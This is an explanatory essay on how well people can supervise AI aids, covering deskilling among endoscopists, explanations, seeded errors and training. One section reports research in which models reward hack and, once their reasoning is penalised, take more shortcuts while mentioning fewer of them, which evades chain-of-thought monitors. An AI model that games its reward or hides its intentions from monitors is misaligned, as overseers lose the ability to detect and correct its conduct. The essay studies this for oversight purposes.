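Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas, but the count depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

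| Share with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors had a statistically significant gain while using AI, and after adjustment for differences between patients, that gain disappeared once they stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that AI left doctors neither better nor worse. However, the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 percent, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

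Pedersen and colleagues also suggest a way to reconcile their results with the Polish ones. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.) The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI makes doctors look less carefully, the effect may wear off after they stop using it. This would be reassuring about permanent damage but less so about supervision, because supervisors are still using the aid.

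### Why people may not notice

A doctor whose skill had slipped as much as the Polish figures suggest would have trouble finding out. Doctors never hear about most of the growths they miss, and the AI may mark many that they would have overlooked. Their own statistics would not help much either, because reliably detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent would take about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 800 after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. At 42 every three months, a doctor would need nearly five years to do 800.

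*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77 percent of physicians said they were concerned about losing their skills. But physicians can have this general worry without knowing which skill is fading. A pilot may even be falsely reassured by a smooth landing, because it depends on the skills that last.

### Learning with the answers at hand

Researchers can run experiments on newcomers by giving some of them an aid and withholding it from others. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026), professional software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish the work significantly faster. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical engineer who had worked without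 AI would outscore about 77 percent of those who had used it. Screen recordings showed that engineers who delegated the work to AI tended to learn less than those who engaged with it. But the engineers chose how to work, so those who engaged may have learned more because they were more interested to begin with.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant with access to the solutions, but lost it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, with 305 people in the final analysis, the AI group solved 57 percent of the last three problems and those who had worked alone solved 74 percent, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20 percent against 11 percent.

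That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The rule removed 43 people from the group working alone and only 6 from the AI group. In the second experiment, with 585 people, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77, or 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The second result is the better estimate. In a further experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group also performed worse and gave up more often.

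People who said they mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65 percent, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people who worked alone. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody lost money by skipping a problem. The experiments therefore show that a little copying makes people do worse immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues treat the cumulative effect of daily use as an open question.

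AI can also teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 people took supervised tests without AI. Those with earlier access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those without, and most of the gain was still there a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts. What newcomers learn from an aid therefore seems to depend heavily on how they use it, and some aids, such as those that only mark a spot on a screen, offer no explanations.

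### When nobody remembers working without the aid

Most of the doctors in the colonoscopy studies had learned to perform the procedure before they used AI. The Polish doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, the Japanese study left out beginners, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies. Their successors will start with AI already in use, much as Bainbridge foresaw process plant operators starting with automation. *Training future endoscopists* (2026), a survey of American trainees, found that many already use AI while they learn. About 82 percent thought every program should offer it, though most would wait until at least the second year of training.

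*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined five randomized trials with 3,158 patients. AI raised the detection rate by about 7 percentage points while it was on. None of the trials later tested whether trainees who had learned with AI could manage without it. The answer could matter for decades, because research cited in the paper found that trainees' detection rates predicted their later performance and improved little after training.

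In a letter printed beside the one from van de Sande and colleagues, gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov describe how trainees might fail to learn. They cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less across the image when AI was on, as if they were looking for the AI's marks instead of for polyps. Trainees who do this may never develop the search routine that experienced doctors already have but neglect when they look for the marks.

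An institution could easily overlook a loss of skill from one generation of supervisors to the next. Suppose that supervisors who learned without the aid catch 60 percent of its errors, and those who learned with it catch 30 percent. Each year, one-thirtieth of the original staff retires and is replaced by people who learned with the aid. The average catch rate falls by only one percentage point a year. After ten years it is still 50 percent, and two-thirds of the staff are veterans who can cover for their colleagues. After thirty years it is 30 percent, and the people who could have taught the old skill have retired.

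Those rates are invented, and the newcomers might not be worse than veterans. People who have always worked with an aid may learn its faults better. Skill at working without the aid is worth preserving only if it helps to catch errors.

### Doing the task and catching the aid's errors

Nearly all of this evidence measures how well people do a task alone. A supervisor has to be right when the aid is wrong, and that ability can change by a different amount than solo performance.

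Suppose that 100 patients each have one growth and an AI marks 90 of the growths. A doctor working alone would find 75, including 7 of the 10 that the AI misses. Some years later, the doctor would find only 69. Their unaided detection rate is then 69 percent whichever six growths they can no longer find, but their usefulness as a supervisor depends on which six those are. If the AI marks all six, the doctor is as useful a supervisor as before. If the AI misses all six, the doctor now catches one of its misses instead of seven, and there is little point in having them check.

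The Polish study's detection rate did not count sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas and can also lead to cancer. Supervision may matter most for these lesions. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) reports that AI's benefits for finding them are smaller or inconsistent, so patients still depend on doctors to spot them. Budzyń and colleagues say the decline could be larger for these lesions, but nobody has tested this.

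In the fraction experiments, the researchers gave the AI the correct solutions, so participants had no reason to look for mistakes. The coding experiment is more relevant, because an engineer who doesn't understand a library will struggle to review code that uses it.

A direct test would give supervisors a set of planted errors before an aid arrives and a comparable set several years later. None of these studies did that. The study of pilots came closest. Casner and colleagues secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then gave the pilots a false heading, a false altitude and a blocked sensor that made every airspeed reading wrong. The pilots had to notice each fault and confirm it by comparing instruments around the cockpit, which was one of the tasks that gave them more trouble than flying by hand.

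## Whether explanations give supervisors grounds to disagree

Supervisors who can no longer do a task well might still catch the aid's errors if the aid explained its answers. Bainbridge wanted computers to use methods that operators could follow, so that anyone who disagreed with a decision could trace it back to the point of disagreement. But the explanation also comes from the aid, so it gives supervisors independent grounds for an override only if it leads them to something they can check without trusting the aid.

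### Two explanations of one warning

Suppose a hospital's AI aid warns a doctor that a patient is probably allergic to penicillin. The warning is wrong because the aid misread a note about the patient's sister.

If the aid explains the warning with a link to the note, the doctor can open it and see that the sister had the reaction. The doctor now has good reason to reject the warning, even if the aid is much better than the doctor at predicting allergies.

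Suppose the aid instead shows a chart of what influenced its answer: 60 percent the patient's notes, 25 percent her asthma and 15 percent her earlier courses of antibiotics. The chart would look much the same if she really were allergic, so the doctor can't use it to judge whether the warning is right, even though the chart fits what the doctor knows about her and may be accurate.

Suppose 50 of the aid's next 1,000 warnings are wrong. If the doctor follows the links, they find a problem with 40 of the wrong warnings and mistakenly object to 5 of the 950 correct ones, so 89 percent of the objections are right. If the doctor relies on the charts instead, they find one explanation in ten unconvincing, whether or not the warning is correct, and so object to 5 wrong warnings and 95 correct ones. Then 5 percent of the objections are right, which is no better than picking warnings at random.

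### More agreement, right or wrong

In early experiments, people whose AI explained its answers did better than people working alone, which seemed to show that explanations help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone would have done better still in those experiments. Anything that made people agree with the AI more, for good reasons or bad, would therefore have raised their scores.

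They therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people online, about 100 for each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that favored the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers prepared.

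On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw its main explanation reached 88 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people gained accuracy where the AI was right and lost it where the AI was wrong.

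The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its explanation did 5 percent better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed some obvious mistakes and began to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried having the AI argue for its second choice whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. After doubting the AI's answer, they still had to work out the right one.

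The AI in these experiments is long out of date, but the logic questions may resemble current conditions more closely than the reviews do. For those questions, the researchers wrote an argument for every option, including the wrong ones, and today's language models can argue for almost any answer. Bansal and colleagues also made the test favorable to explanations by using an AI about as accurate as the people. They expected a benefit to be harder to show when one party is much more accurate than the other, as happens when an aid outperforms its supervisor.

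### When a person can verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Its clearest example is a maze. If an AI reports only that a maze has a way through, a person has to solve the maze to confirm this. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

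The format of an explanation matters less than whether a person can use it to check the AI's answer. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, a person can settle the question by reading that sentence. Highlighting praise for the special effects in a film review does little to show that the AI was right to judge the review positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

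Fok and Weld collected results for 29 tasks from earlier studies and judged that on 24 of them the explanations did not let people verify the answer. On 21 of those 24, people working with the AI did no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. On the other three, they did equally well without the explanations. On the five tasks where people could verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than either alone. Verification may not explain this difference, because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves and tasks with checkable answers also differ from the rest in other ways.

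They also separate verifiability from *faithfulness*, which is whether an explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. The chart in the penicillin example was faithful but useless to the doctor. An explanation that the AI made up afterwards could still be useful if it led the doctor to the right note. Faithful explanations may be more valuable to developers, who want to know whether a system will go wrong in new settings.

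Perfectly verifiable explanations would greatly reduce the skill a supervisor needs. In the earlier example, the aid is right 95 percent of the time and the supervisor 80 percent. If the supervisor could always tell from the explanation whether the aid was right, the supervisor's accuracy with the aid would be 99 percent. It would still be 98.25 percent if the supervisor's own accuracy had slipped to 65 percent. Deskilling would then do little harm, as long as supervisors kept the knowledge they needed to check explanations.

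Most aids can't offer explanations that let people verify the answer. Even in the maze, a valid path confirms an answer, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists. Similarly, with the penicillin aid, a single note can confirm an allergy, but a doctor could read the patient's whole record and still might not know that she has none. Predictions are even harder to verify. A Spanish police officer can check whether VioGén has the right facts about a violent man, and may catch an error that way, but nobody can check in advance whether he will attack.

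An explanation may also reveal a bad reason for a correct answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor should distrust its reasoning, but the patient may still have cancer. The doctor then has to read the scan from scratch, and their skill at doing so may have declined.

### Checking part of a long argument

Some answers rest on more facts than anyone has time to check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask when a person can accept such an answer after checking only parts of it, without seeing how the AI produced it. In one example, an AI presents a conference schedule as free of conflicts. The organizer picks requirements at random, such as a speaker's free hours or a room's bookings, and checks each against fixed records. A schedule with a conflict has a known chance of failing these checks, however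 the AI defends it.

If a schedule must meet 200 requirements, an organizer who checks 50 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding a violation when there are ten, but only a 25 percent chance when there is one. Partial checking is therefore likely to miss a single mistake, even a fatal one, though it works well on answers with many mistakes. The organizer also has to choose which requirements to check, because an AI that chose them could leave out the ones its schedule violates.

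Zhang and colleagues also allow for human mistakes. Their scheme rejects an answer after one failed check. If the organizer misreads one sound entry in a hundred as a conflict and makes 50 checks per schedule, they will reject about 40 percent of the schedules that have no conflict. More checks catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. The guarantees are mathematical, and Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme only with AI models in both roles, so they did not measure how reliably people carry out such checks.

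### Explanations with and without feedback

People might learn to use explanations that they can't verify on the spot, but only if they later find out whether the aid was right. For example, a doctor who learned which warnings were wrong could notice that the aid often errs when it relies on old notes.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such learning in the 74 studies from Vaccaro's meta-analysis. Only 10 of the studies gave participants outcome feedback. Berger and colleagues compared results using Hedges' *g*, which here is the average performance of the person and AI together minus that of whichever did better alone, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much performance varies). If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.3 means the pair scored 3 points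 higher on average than the better of the two alone.

When people saw explanations but got no feedback, the human-AI pair clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, 95% CI −0.48 to −0.11). When people got both, the estimate was positive, but the interval included zero (*g* = 0.3, 95% CI −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This comparison is between studies, because none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment. The studies that gave feedback may have had easier tasks, or AI systems closer to human accuracy. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for other study features one at a time, and the results pointed in the same direction. But the estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only four studies.

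One of the four is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who told participants after every question whether they had been right. The human-AI pairs beat both the people alone and the AI alone, which counts as a success by this measure, but they did about as well without explanations. A positive *g* shows that the pair outperformed its members but does not show that the explanations helped.

Experiments that give feedback also give far more of it than most supervisors can expect. Nearly all of the results with feedback came from experiments that gave it after every case, whereas a doctor may never hear about a growth they missed. Participants typically judged only 30 cases. If an aid errs once in a hundred cases, about three in four participants would never see it make a mistake in those 30, and so could not learn what its mistakes look like.

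In the three studies for which they had case-by-case data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a more accurate AI when they had informative signals to learn from. This raises accuracy, but recognizing the few cases in which the AI is wrong is a different skill. Outcome feedback is a promising remedy, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it directly.

### AI systems that write out their reasoning

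Many AI models now write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps resemble the trail Bainbridge wanted operators to have, but they may omit things that influenced the answer. A chain of thought can therefore make sense and still be a poor record of how the model reached its answer.

A model's chain of thought is still often informative. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes a test in which one AI model monitored another for *reward hacking*, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The monitor performed much better when it could read the other model's chain of thought than when it saw only that model's actions and outputs. Sometimes the monitored model had plainly written that it meant to subvert the task.

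Training can make such admissions rarer without reducing the behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent over the run.

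Suppose a supervisor reads the reasoning of a model that at first took shortcuts in 100 of every 1,000 tasks, and that this number then rose by 26 percent.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Chance of a shortcut when the reasoning mentions none | 1.2% | 5.0% |

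The supervisor would find fewer shortcuts and might conclude that the model had improved. Reasoning that mentioned a shortcut would still give the supervisor an excellent reason to step in, but reasoning that mentioned none would be only about a quarter as reassuring as before.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change, though the evidence is only one pair of small runs. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Developers who train on supervisors' approvals could unintentionally create the same pressure if supervisors reject work whose reasoning looks bad.

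Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth" to do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence, according to press reports relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

Researchers can instead try to translate the model's internal activity into text, a method that doesn't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. But the supervisor then has to trust a second tool whose work they can't check, so these translations are more useful for picking out cases to examine more closely than for proving that the aid is wrong.

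## Training methods meant to preserve independent judgement

Few aids can explain their answers in a way supervisors can check, so supervisors usually have to find their own reasons to override one. Institutions try to preserve this ability by having supervisors work without the aid, practise responding to its failures, decide before seeing its answer, or look for errors planted in their ordinary work. Supervisors can also study an aid that outperforms them and try to catch up with it.

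### Working without the aid

Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when the workload is low. This keeps pilots practised at handling the aircraft in case the automation fails altogether. But the Boeing 747 pilots in the simulator experiment had kept that skill fairly well and had more trouble navigating and diagnosing problems. To keep the skills that supervision depends on, pilots would also have to practise working out where they are and what the aircraft should do next.

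Experience gives some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) breaks down the results of the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. For very experienced readers it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, so even they rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly.

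A long career is different from an occasional unaided shift, though, and nobody has established how much unaided work is enough to preserve independent judgement. The Polish doctors were still doing about half their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell.

Unaided work also leads to more errors when the aid is more accurate than the supervisor. Suppose a supervisor who is right 80 percent of the time handles 4,000 cases a year, 200 of them without an aid that is right 95 percent of the time. The supervisor makes about 40 errors in those 200 cases, where the aid would have made about 10. The aid makes about 190 errors in the other 3,800. To offset the 30 extra errors, the practice has to help the supervisor correct 30 more of those 190 without changing any more correct answers to wrong ones, which would be difficult but perhaps possible.

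If the aid is right 99 percent of the time, the same practice causes 38 extra errors, and the aid makes only 38 errors in the rest of the year. The practice would prevent as many errors as it causes only if it turned a supervisor who caught none of the aid's errors into one who caught all of them. Supervisors of very good aids should therefore do most of their practice in simulators or on old cases with known outcomes. Live unaided work is easier to justify if the aid sometimes breaks down and someone has to take over at once.

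### Rehearsing the aid's failures

In a simulator, trainers can make the aid fail as often as they like without hurting anyone. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this kind of training with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated life support system for a spacecraft. An aid raised the alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also call up tank levels, gas flows and recent readings, so they could check the aid's output for themselves.

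The students first practised finding and managing faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it might fail. For about half of the students, the aid did not respond to two of ten faults. For the others, it handled all ten correctly. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had already seen the aid miss faults.

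The students without the special training soon caught up, apparently because they had learned about as much from a single real failure of the aid. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22 percent of them overlooked it, compared with 18 percent of the specially trained students.

At the end of the test, the aid signalled a fault but misdiagnosed it. This time 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the groups barely differed. Practice with missed alarms had taught students to watch the gauges when there was no alarm, but not to doubt the aid's diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely between alarms. They conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs.

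The groups were small and were tested on the day they trained, with an aid that had failed in a fifth of the training faults. The results don't show how long the wariness would last if the aid then worked perfectly for a year. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That seems too strong for missed alarms, where the training cut the first oversights by more than three-quarters, but it fits the results for the wrong diagnosis.

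Warnings are cheaper than simulators but do less to preserve independent judgement. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in an image. People can do this well alone, but the AI that advised them made systematic mistakes. Participants followed its wrong advice less when told that it was wrong 20 percent of the time than when told that it was right 80 percent of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. In another of the paper's experiments, people who were warned about the AI and had its help still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

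The timing of failures matters too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. This suggests showing trainees failures at the start, but Vicente and Matute point out that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), an experiment with 577 people, those who saw more errors used the AI less, whether the tasks were easy or hard. A supervisor of a good aid needs to distrust it only in the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

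### Teaching people where the aid fails

Trainers can try to teach supervisors directly how the system works, and Patriot soldiers seem to want this. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) asked them to rank eight problems by the harm they could do. The soldiers ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works first and automation bias seventh.

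In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025), 20 people marked which multiple-choice questions they would use a language model to answer. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen predicted the model's failures better the second time. But accuracy fell on four subjects. On moral scenarios, it dropped from 64 to 12 percent, apparently because participants applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit.

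The study had no comparison group, and a second look at the same questions may have helped by itself. An earlier study taught people the same descriptions, but their answers with the model's help were no more accurate afterwards. The two results may be compatible, because people who know that a model is probably wrong may still not know the right answer.

A more serious difficulty is that trainers have less to teach about better models. Stringham and colleagues looked for kinds of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such kinds, which accounted for 37.6 percent of its errors. The more accurate GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2 percent. The drop is partly due to the method, since any fixed cutoff will pick out fewer weak spots in a stronger model. Trainers could lower the cutoff, but then most of their warnings would be about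 correct answers. If the aid is right 90 percent of the time in some kind of case, a supervisor who has learned to be suspicious still needs a way to find the wrong 10 percent.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Requiring supervisors to commit to an answer before they see the aid's answer gives them practice at the whole task. Patients or passengers lose nothing, because the aid's answer is still available afterwards. However, deciding first takes longer. If a case takes five minutes to judge from scratch and one minute to check, deciding first would add about 270 hours a year across 4,000 cases, or about 27 hours if done in one case out of ten.

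The method also leaves a record of the supervisor's first answer. Without it, when a supervisor accepts a wrong answer from the aid, the institution usually can't tell whether the aid misled them or they would have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, discusses separating the two by counting the cases in which someone's first answer was right but they changed it because of the aid's wrong answer.

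Earlier experiments, summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), found that people rely too much on AI less often when they decide before seeing its advice, but this doesn't eliminate the problem. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The public switched from a right answer to wrong advice in 9.0 percent of cases and the cadets in 3.9 percent. But the cadets were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice.

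Sticking to a first answer helps only when that answer is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong feedback from an AI reduced accuracy by 9.6 percent among radiography students and 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers. The radiographers also trusted the AI less, which the paper suggests may have anchored them to their first decisions. This habit is fairly safe with a poor aid, like the one in that study, but it would do more harm than good with an aid that is usually right when it and the user disagree.

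Deciding first therefore preserves the supervisor's evidence but doesn't settle how to use it when the supervisor and the aid disagree. In the earlier example of a 95 percent aid and an 80 percent supervisor, the supervisor is right in only 40 of the 230 disagreements. Suppose a second supervisor, equally accurate and with errors independent of both, judges those 230 cases without seeing either answer. The two supervisors will agree against the aid in 70 cases and be right in only 32 of them. Three such supervisors would all have to agree before they were more likely to be right than the aid, or four if the aid is right 99 percent of the time. Real supervisors tend to make the same mistakes, so more of them would have to agree.

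Most institutions would do better to treat a disagreement between a supervisor and an AI aid as a reason to look for evidence that neither has used, such as another test or a phone call to a witness. They would still have to decide which disagreements deserve the effort.

### Planting errors in live work

Airport security officers search X-ray images of bags for bombs that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When an officer reports something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the item was an inserted image. Officers get practice at searching and a reason to stay alert. They also get feedback on their decisions, which real bags seldom provide.

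Seeded errors can show who is better at the job. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw at one airport over four years. The system planted an item in 2.9 percent of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who were one standard deviation above average at detecting planted images had almost 50 percent better odds of finding the real item.

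Planted images are less good at showing how well officers detect items. Officers found 79 percent of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the planted images. Their scores on planted images rose over the four years, either because the officers improved or because they had come to recognize the images. The study did not compare them with officers who never saw planted images, so it can't show how much the practice improved their detection.

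Some planted images are easy to recognize as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images. About a third contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray but only 8 percent for items projected into bags, so better placement would solve much of the problem. Until placement improves, officers may learn to look for bad editing instead of weapons.

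Buser and colleagues warn that officers who encounter threats only in planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it planted nothing there. Similarly, a radiologist who questions an AI's answer and then learns that the case wasn't a test could assume the answer is correct.

The airport had no usable figures for false alarms either. These matter as much as the catch rate when the aid is accurate, so an institution that seeds errors should also count how often supervisors challenge answers that later prove correct.

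Baggage screening also differs from supervision because the X-ray machines in this study did not assess the bags, so an officer who spotted a gun didn't have to contradict the machine. A supervisor who spots a seeded error in an aid's work also has to trust their own judgement over a system that is nearly always right. Results from airports may therefore understate how hard the supervisor's task is.

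### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose a supervisor catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 14 percentage points, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from 46 to 74 percent.

Without seeding, the institution would have to wait for the aid to make real mistakes and then identify them. The table shows how long this would take for a supervisor who handles 4,000 cases a year and catches 60 percent of errors.

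| Errors in the test | Margin of error | Wait if the aid errs in 1% of cases | Wait if it errs in 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 5,000 cases, or 15 months | 50,000 cases, or 12.5 years |
| 100 | ±10 points | 10,000 cases, or 2.5 years | 100,000 cases, or 25 years |
| 400 | ±5 points | 40,000 cases, or 10 years | 400,000 cases, or 100 years |

When an aid is very accurate, seeding errors is the only practical way to measure an individual supervisor's catch rate. Even then, reliably detecting a fall from 60 to 50 percent would take nearly 400 seeded errors before the fall and as many after it.

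The airport data lead to a similar conclusion. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that comes from ability rather than luck. About 100 planted images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 images in half a year, and no officer saw that many in the last half-year. As officers got better at finding the images, their scores bunched near the top, which made it harder to tell the officers apart. The airport could have kept the test informative by replacing the easiest images.

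An institution can learn about a whole department much sooner than about one supervisor. If 20 similar supervisors each see 20 seeded errors, the 400 results give a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points.

Adding more seeded errors probably helps vigilance, but it also means that supervisors learn what errors look like almost entirely from the people who plant them. If an aid errs in 0.1 percent of cases, a supervisor who reviews 4,000 cases a year sees 4 real errors. With 50 seeded errors added, 93 percent of the errors the supervisor sees are artificial.

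### Learning from the better player

All these methods try to preserve what supervisors already know. Supervisors might also learn from an aid that outperforms them. Go and chess provide good evidence on this because a computer can score every move.

The program AlphaGo beat a human world champion at Go in March 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. The study used another superhuman program, KataGo, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. Professionals improved little in the 66 years before superhuman programs arrived. Afterwards, their average loss in winning chance per move shrank by about 0.6 percentage points,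 and by about 1.1 points for moves that took a game into a sequence no professional had played before.

A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so these small gains could add up to a considerable advantage over an opponent from the earlier period. There is no comparison group of players without access to the programs, but the change came suddenly after decades of little progress, so the programs are the most likely explanation.

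The players seem to have learned something general about the game rather than just memorizing the programs' moves. Quality also rose among moves that differed from KataGo's choice, among moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's recommendations, and among moves after the 20th, by which point 99 percent of games had reached a sequence new to professional play. The best programs still beat the best professionals.

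Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people more directly what AlphaZero had learned about chess by playing against itself. They searched the program's internal activity for ideas that another AI could learn and that seemed new to human chess. Four grandmasters then tried to find the right moves in positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again with new positions. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44.

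On average, the four top professional players matched AlphaZero's choices 24 percent of the time in the first test and about 47 percent in the second, which is less than a third of the way to full agreement. With so few players and no comparison group, some of the gain may have come from practice or from easier positions in the second test. Still, the players apparently learned something from AlphaZero in a short time.

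It is less clear that this would make them better supervisors. Both studies use the program's judgement as the standard of correctness and measure how far players moved toward it, so a player who saw something the program had missed would get no credit. A supervisor also has to disagree with the program when it is wrong, which neither study measures.

A supervisor who studies an AI aid's answers may pick up some of its mistakes along with its knowledge. For example, an aid might be wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, while a supervisor is right in 800, including 40 of those 50. After a year of studying the aid's answers, the supervisor might be right in 900 cases but in only 20 of the 50. The supervisor would then be much better at the job but half as useful for correcting the aid. Earlier research by Vicente and Matute gives a reason to take this risk seriously, because people who had worked with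 a biased AI repeated its bias when they later made decisions alone.

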